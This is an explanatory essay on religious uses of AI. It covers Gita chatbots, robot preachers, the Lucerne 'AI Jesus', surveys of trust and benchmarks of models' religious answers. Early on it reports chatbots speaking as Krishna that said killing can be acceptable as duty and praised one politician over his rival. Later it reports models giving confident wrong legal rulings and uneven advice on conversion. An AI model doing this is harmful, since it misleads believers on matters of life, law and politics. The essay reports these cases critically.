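In early 2023, independent programmers in India released several chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita, some of them called GitaGPT. One developer claimed 100,000 users within days. The Gita is a conversation before a battle. The warrior Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and doesn't want to fight. Krishna, a god acting as his charioteer, tells him that fighting is his duty.

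Some of the chatbots answered in the first person as Krishna. When the technology magazine Rest of World tried them that spring, three said that killing could be acceptable if it was a person's duty, or dharma. Some also praised Prime Minister Narendra Modi and expressed doubts about his rival Rahul Gandhi.

The chatbots' answer about killing is in the Gita, but Krishna gives it to one particular warrior on a battlefield, and Hindus have argued for centuries about what it means for anyone else. Mahatma Gandhi read the battle as a struggle inside each person and drew non-violence from it. A teacher who explained the verse to an angry young man would be expected, much like a mufti, to know who was asking. The chatbots ignored both the commentary and the questioner, and gave the answer as if Krishna were speaking. Their political answers can't be defended as scripture at all, since the Gita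 contains nothing about Indian elections.

No Hindu body could recall these programs or issue a ruling that all Hindus would accept. Religious organisations have mostly responded by building their own. In 2025 the Isha Foundation, founded by the guru Sadhguru, released a meditation app with AI that draws on his teachings. Pope Leo turned down an AI double of himself, but the foundation evidently thinks software can pass on Sadhguru's advice. Users of its app know who is responsible for that advice, which is an advantage over the Gita programs.

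Hindu temples have been more interested in machines for ritual and crowd management. Some Hindus have used a robotic arm to wave the lamp in front of an image during worship, and a temple in Kerala took in a mechanical elephant in 2023 in place of a live one. The anthropologist Holly Walters has found devotees divided over such devices. A machine performs the ritual the same way each time, which is useful when a ritual must be performed correctly, but some people fear that worshippers will become unnecessary. Hindu priests already use rites to invite a god to be present in a manufactured statue, so it is hard to argue that a made thing can never be sacred. But that doesn't mean a god speaks through an app no priest has consecrated.

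### Where they disagree

| Who | Standing | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta | State fatwa office | Nobody may rely on AI for a fatwa; muftis should learn to use it |
| Uzbekistan's Fatwa Center | Official body | Muslims may not seek religious answers from AI |
| Singapore's Islamic Religious Council | Official body | AI may help with research; scholars decide |
| Conservative law committee | Official body | AI may assist; a human stays responsible |
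| Aharon Harel | Individual rabbi | AI may find sources; it could not rule even if accurate |
| Skver Hasidim | One community | No AI |
| Kodai-ji | One temple | An android may preach a prepared sermon |
| Isha Foundation | A guru's organisation | AI may pass on the guru's teaching |
| Makers of the Gita chatbots | Developers | Software may answer as Krishna |

Harel and al-Sharif object to any machine issuing religious rulings, because they think whoever issues a ruling must be able to bear responsibility for it, so better software would not change their minds. Ayyad gives that reason too, but his formal ruling depends more on the errors current programs make, so a later mufti could revise it without giving up any principle. The Skver ban goes furthest, and has the least to do with who may issue rulings.

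Jewish and Muslim authorities differ from Buddhist and Hindu ones partly because of what users may do with an answer. If a rabbi or mufti gets a divorce wrong, someone may remarry while still married to someone else. A weak sermon on emptiness does less damage, so a temple can experiment with less risk. But the Gita chatbots' answers on killing could have done more harm than a mistaken ruling about an oven, even though the chatbots offered only teaching.

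## What happens when people take religious guidance from a machine?

Many objections to AI preachers and counsellors rest partly on religious leaders' predictions that machines will mislead believers, weaken faith and leave people with less human contact. Psychologists, pollsters and computer scientists have started to test some of these predictions. The best experiments are about preaching, and one of them took place at Kodai-ji, the Kyoto temple where the android Mindar gives sermons.

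### Three experiments with machine preachers

Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), start from the theory that people believe preachers more when their actions show they mean what they say. Someone who says a strange mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating it. Similarly, a monk who fasts or a priest who stays celibate gives something up for his beliefs, and people take that as a sign that he is sincere. A robot has nothing to give up, so on this theory it should be less convincing.

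The researchers tested this in two temples, where they measured religious commitment mainly by donations, and online, where they asked people to rate it.

| | Kodai-ji, Kyoto | Taoist temple, Singapore | Online, US Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 398 | 239 | 274 |
| Random assignment | No | By day | By person |
| Credibility, machine against human | 3.12 against 3.51 out of 5 | 1.15 points lower out of 5 | 4.40 against 7.55 out of 10 |
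| Commitment, machine against human | 68% gave money, against 80% | Gave about 27% less | 5.41 against 6.41 out of 10 |

For six weeks during the pandemic, researchers surveyed visitors outside two neighbouring halls at Kodai-ji. The robot Mindar preached in one hall and a human priest in the other. Each visitor who completed the survey received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could donate any of it to the temple. Visitors who had heard Mindar were less likely to donate anything, though about as likely to donate the whole amount. The difference was concentrated among people who thought highly of human priests.

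Nobody assigned these visitors to a hall, and the two groups already differed. Only 39 per cent of those who heard Mindar believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of those who heard the priest. The sermons differed too, since Mindar always gives the same 25-minute talk with special effects. The gap in donations remained when the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier gifts to the temple. Their figures for earlier gifts are inconsistent, because they report that 64 per cent of all visitors had given before, but only 26 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other. This probably matters little, since the result is much the same without adjusting for earlier gifts.

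The team also checked whether visitors might have thought that a temple with an expensive android didn't need their money. In an online study of 100 people, those who read about Mindar rated the temple no richer, and its monks no lazier, than the others did, according to the supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*.

At a temple in Singapore, either a robot or a human preacher delivered the same sermon on randomly chosen days. The sermon was two chapters of the Tao Te Ching, Taoism's best-known scripture. Visitors then decided how much of their payment of five Singapore dollars to donate. Those who heard the robot gave less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. They were also slightly less inclined to pass on the message, though that difference was barely statistically significant. They rated the temple as less credible, by 0.8 points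 out of 5, so using a robot preacher may hurt an institution's reputation.

This is better evidence than the Kyoto study, but weaker than if the researchers had randomised the 239 visitors individually. They randomised days instead and had only two weeks, so they were comparing about 14 days at most. If something else made visitors more generous on two or three of the human preacher's days, it could have produced part of the gap. The team had hoped for 400 participants, but pandemic rules allowed only five people in the temple at a time.

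In the online experiment, everyone read the same short sermon about God's power, which Jackson had written. The researchers told about half the readers that an AI program wrote it and the rest that a preacher did. Readers then imagined hearing it at their own church and rated how committed they would feel. Those who were told an AI wrote it gave lower ratings, and since only the label differed, the label must have caused the drop. Readers thought the supposed AI had much less of a mind than a preacher, and those who saw less of a mind in the author also found the author less credible and less likeable.

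But no AI had written anything in the experiment, and the readers were predicting their own feelings. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT came out, when few people had read much AI writing. One credibility question was whether the author believed the sermon. Anyone who thinks machines have no beliefs has to give a low score, which guarantees part of the gap.

All three studies compared a machine with a human preacher, and none included a group that heard no sermon. They therefore can't show whether an AI sermon is better than none, which may be the real choice in a parish that sees a priest four times a year. Jackson and colleagues also measured people only once, straight after the sermon, and acknowledge that they didn't measure strength of belief or closeness to a religious community. The studies are fairly good evidence that replacing a human preacher with a machine somewhat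 reduces goodwill toward a temple that day, but they don't show that it weakens faith.

Another paper Jackson co-wrote in 2023, *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, does deal with faith itself. It uses data on millions of people and reports that religion has declined fastest in countries and regions with many robots, and that people who moved into jobs with more exposure to AI became less likely to believe in God. Countries with many robots also differ from others in many other ways, and although the researchers adjusted for the main economic and technological differences, they can't have accounted for them all. Even if automation does cause the decline, most of this exposure has nothing to do with sermons, and a church that banned AI preachers would still have members who use AI at work.

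### The AI Jesus in Lucerne

Unlike Mindar, the AI Jesus in Lucerne answered questions. From 23 August to 20 October 2024, visitors to St Peter's Chapel could sit in a confessional and talk to a bearded man on a screen behind the lattice, according to *Deus in machina*, a page by the Immersive Realities Research Lab, the university team that built the installation with the chapel.

Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues describe the system in *Deus in Machina*. Software turned the visitor's words into text, searched for related Bible verses and sent both to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to answer as Jesus Christ. After a set number of exchanges, the Jesus figure ended with a prayer or blessing. Staff and written notices told visitors that this was not confession and that they shouldn't give personal details.

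Visitors had about 900 conversations with the AI Jesus, some of them on return visits. They raised subjects such as loneliness, the afterlife, war and sexual abuse in the Catholic Church, according to ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*. Most described themselves as Christians, and Marco Schmid, the theologian who led the project, said people "didn't come to make jokes".

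Schmid told the Italian news site stol.it that 60 per cent of the 290 people who filled in a questionnaire, about 174, had felt "religiously and spiritually stimulated" (in German). Many reports made the stronger claim that two-thirds of visitors had had a spiritual experience, which GovTech traces to Schmid's account of feedback from just over 230 people, before the final count. People might feel religiously stimulated by a good documentary about a monastery, for example, without calling it a spiritual experience.

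We can't infer from even the lower figure how most people would react. The visitors had chosen to talk to an AI Jesus, and some had travelled a long way to do it. Most conversations didn't lead to a questionnaire, and people who left bored or annoyed may have been less likely to fill one in. The conversations also took place in a medieval chapel, in a booth that many Catholics associate with forgiveness. To separate the machine's effect from that of the setting, the team would have needed to replace it on some days with a pastor or a card with a Bible verse in the same booth.

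The makers had earlier tested a voice-only version on 18 people recruited through friends and social media. The reactions were mostly favourable, but such a small group of volunteers provides little evidence. The transcripts of the 900 conversations might provide much more, but the team had not fully analysed them when its paper came out in October 2025.

Some people in the project say they were spiritually moved while talking to a machine, which does count against the strong claim that nobody could be. Haslbauer and colleagues write only of a "first indication".

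Critics objected to both the answers and the idea. Anna Puzio, a theologian who is open to AI in religion, told stol.it that the figure was a very Western Jesus of a kind theologians had long abandoned. She also thought the program used old religious texts without interpreting them, and that this produced outdated ideas about women and could strengthen fundamentalism. A local reporter found some answers "trite" and repetitive. Schmid himself complained that the answers came without pauses, like shots from a cannon, though he added that human preachers are often bad too. Commenters online called the project blasphemous.

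Kenneth Cukier, of the American group AI and Faith, told ABC News that the installation felt "a little bit infantile" and might draw people away from something deeper. Puzio's complaint seems the most serious, because a newer model could easily be less trite and still repeat old ideas about women in a warm voice. There is no plan to bring the AI Jesus back, according to heise online's *Art experiment*.

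### How many people use AI for religion, and how far they trust it

Most religious use of AI takes place without a theologian present. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,514 American adults from November 2025. Barna, a polling firm that specialises in Christianity, did the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. Thirty per cent of adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among practising Christians, 34 per cent agreed and 60 per cent disagreed. Among millennials, 44 per cent agreed.

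The report's title claims more than these answers show. Someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could truthfully call them equally trustworthy, and there must be a fair number of such people among adults who never go to church. Trusting AI is also different from asking it questions. Elsewhere in the research, Barna found that questions about faith were among practising Christians' least common uses of AI. Still, according to Barna's summary of trends for 2026, about four in ten said it had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, so many of them presumably ask about faith now and then.

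Nearly half of practising Christians would trust AI's advice on spiritual growth, yet 83 per cent fear that it will misinterpret scripture and 73 per cent fear that people will lose their faith because of it. These fears are common among believers, but that is not evidence that they are correct.

Surveys of clergy give different figures for how many use AI. In Barna's *New Research*, which covers 442 American Protestant pastors, only 13 per cent didn't use it at all. In the Lifeway survey, only 42 per cent used it, even counting those just experimenting, and 38 per cent were ignoring or avoiding it. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. A pastor who occasionally makes a poster with AI counts as a user for Barna, but might well tell Lifeway that he is ignoring it. Barna also surveyed pastors online, where it is easier to reach those who like technology.

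Estimates of how many pastors use AI for sermons vary just as widely. Barna found that 24 per cent of pastors write or edit sermons with AI, while ChurchTechToday, a trade site, reports a 2026 survey in which 64 per cent of preachers used it in sermon preparation. Both figures could be accurate, because "preparation" can mean as little as looking up one Greek word. In the Lifeway survey, 44 per cent of Protestant churchgoers saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare a sermon and 43 per cent disagreed, according to Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026).

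Barna's results may seem to contradict the experiments, in which people found machine preachers less credible. The difference matters because believers who distrust machines are less likely to be misled by them. Attitudes may have changed since ChatGPT came out, and people may want different things from a preacher than from a source of advice. Someone can trust a chatbot to explain the Book of Job without looking to it as an example of how to suffer.

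### How good the answers are

Whether this trust is dangerous depends partly on the answers the programs give. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested whether models could give the rulings of each of the four main Sunni schools of Islamic law. The schools differ on many points, so an answer can be right for one Muslim and wrong for another. The paper also tested whether models declined to answer when they should.

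GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Google's Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar were better at declining to answer. That may matter more to someone asking about a divorce, since being told to ask a scholar does less damage than a confident wrong answer. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English, although Arabic is the language of the Quran and the classical legal texts. These results support the Grand Mufti of Egypt's warning about errors, at least for models from 2025. Today's models are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes.

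A chatbot can also get its facts right and still favour one religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined how 20 models respond to questions about religious conversion, across 14 religious categories. A model would be uneven if, for example, it encouraged a Muslim considering conversion to Buddhism but urged caution on a Buddhist considering conversion to Islam. Every model was uneven in some way. The patterns held when the researchers reworded the questions, but they differed between models, so the advice a person gets on changing religion may depend on which company's chatbot they use.

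This result is worrying, though another AI model did the scoring and each test was a single exchange rather than a long conversation. Perfect evenness may also not be the right aim. People who leave some religious groups lose their families, and a counsellor who mentioned this only to members of those groups would be uneven for a good reason.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) examines a less obvious problem, advice that leaves religion out. Its benchmark uses 150 everyday ethical questions to compare how often 27 models mention religion with how much people expect them to. For example, a Catholic who asks whether to move her father into a care home might get sensible, accurate advice about costs and her own health but nothing about honouring one's parents, which she might also have wanted. The measure is crude because any mention of religion counts, even a suggestion to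 talk to a priest.

Counsel is the hardest thing to test. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) describes a benchmark built by Fide AI, an institute that sets standards for religious AI. The benchmark has a set of pastoral situations, a scoring guide and a panel of judges. Any such guide has to define good advice, and a Catholic and a Southern Baptist would score the same answer to Marta's question about remarrying quite differently.

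The prediction that machines will mislead believers has the most support of the three. But these tests measure the programs, not the people who use them, and a wrong answer does no harm if the reader spots it. In an interview for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), a 31-year-old man described AI videos in which Krishna says things that aren't in the Gita. He knew the text well enough to notice, but a viewer who had never read it might not. Researchers could study this fairly easily by giving believers answers with known errors and counting how many people check them.

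### Whether people will see less of each other

There is much less evidence on human contact. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Chatbots could replace human contact for these adults, but some may have had nobody to talk to before, and others may still ring a friend afterwards.

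Haslbauer and colleagues write that the few people who kept returning to the AI Jesus in Lucerne often seemed to be looking for connection, which is what Leo XIV fears. But many visitors wanted to go on talking afterwards, and there was often a theologian outside the booth to talk to. An autistic woman told Schmid that the AI Jesus was easier for her than a person. Schmid thinks such a conversation could be a first step for people too ashamed to approach a pastor, but nobody has reported how many of his visitors later approached one.

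AI could even increase contact if it saved clergy time. In Barna's research, organising events, managing staff and administration fill pastors' calendars, and about a third of pastors already use AI for administrative tasks. A pastor who spends an hour less on emails might use it to visit someone in hospital, or might spend it on other administration. A proper test would give a chatbot to randomly chosen congregations and compare them with the rest on how often members met clergy and one another over the next year. None of the studies described here ran such a test, so the prediction that contact will shrink is still only a plausible guess.

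### What no experiment could settle

Even if that test showed that people with the chatbot prayed more, gave more and visited their neighbours more often, the Catholic Church still wouldn't let it hear confessions. The Church has never made a priest's standing depend on his results. In the fourth and fifth centuries, Augustine and other bishops insisted that a sacrament is valid even when the priest is a bad man, and that is still Catholic teaching. Good results also wouldn't qualify a machine in the eyes of Muslim scholars who hold that a mufti must be able to answer for his verdict, or of Orthodox churches that require ordination by a bishop.

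Other religious positions are easier to test against evidence. One is the Southern Baptist complaint that AI counsel is impersonal. Another is the view of Tensho Goto, the priest who welcomed Mindar, that it doesn't matter who or what represents the Buddha's teaching. Donations at his temple suggest that it matters to some listeners, though it may not affect whether the teaching is true.

Leo gave two reasons for telling priests not to let AI write their homilies. The first, that an unused mind weakens, could be tested by comparing priests' preaching before and after they started using AI. The second was that AI can never share the faith. The Christians in the online experiment seem to agree, since they doubted that the supposed AI believed its own sermon. But a survey of that kind can show only what people think about machines, not whether they are right.
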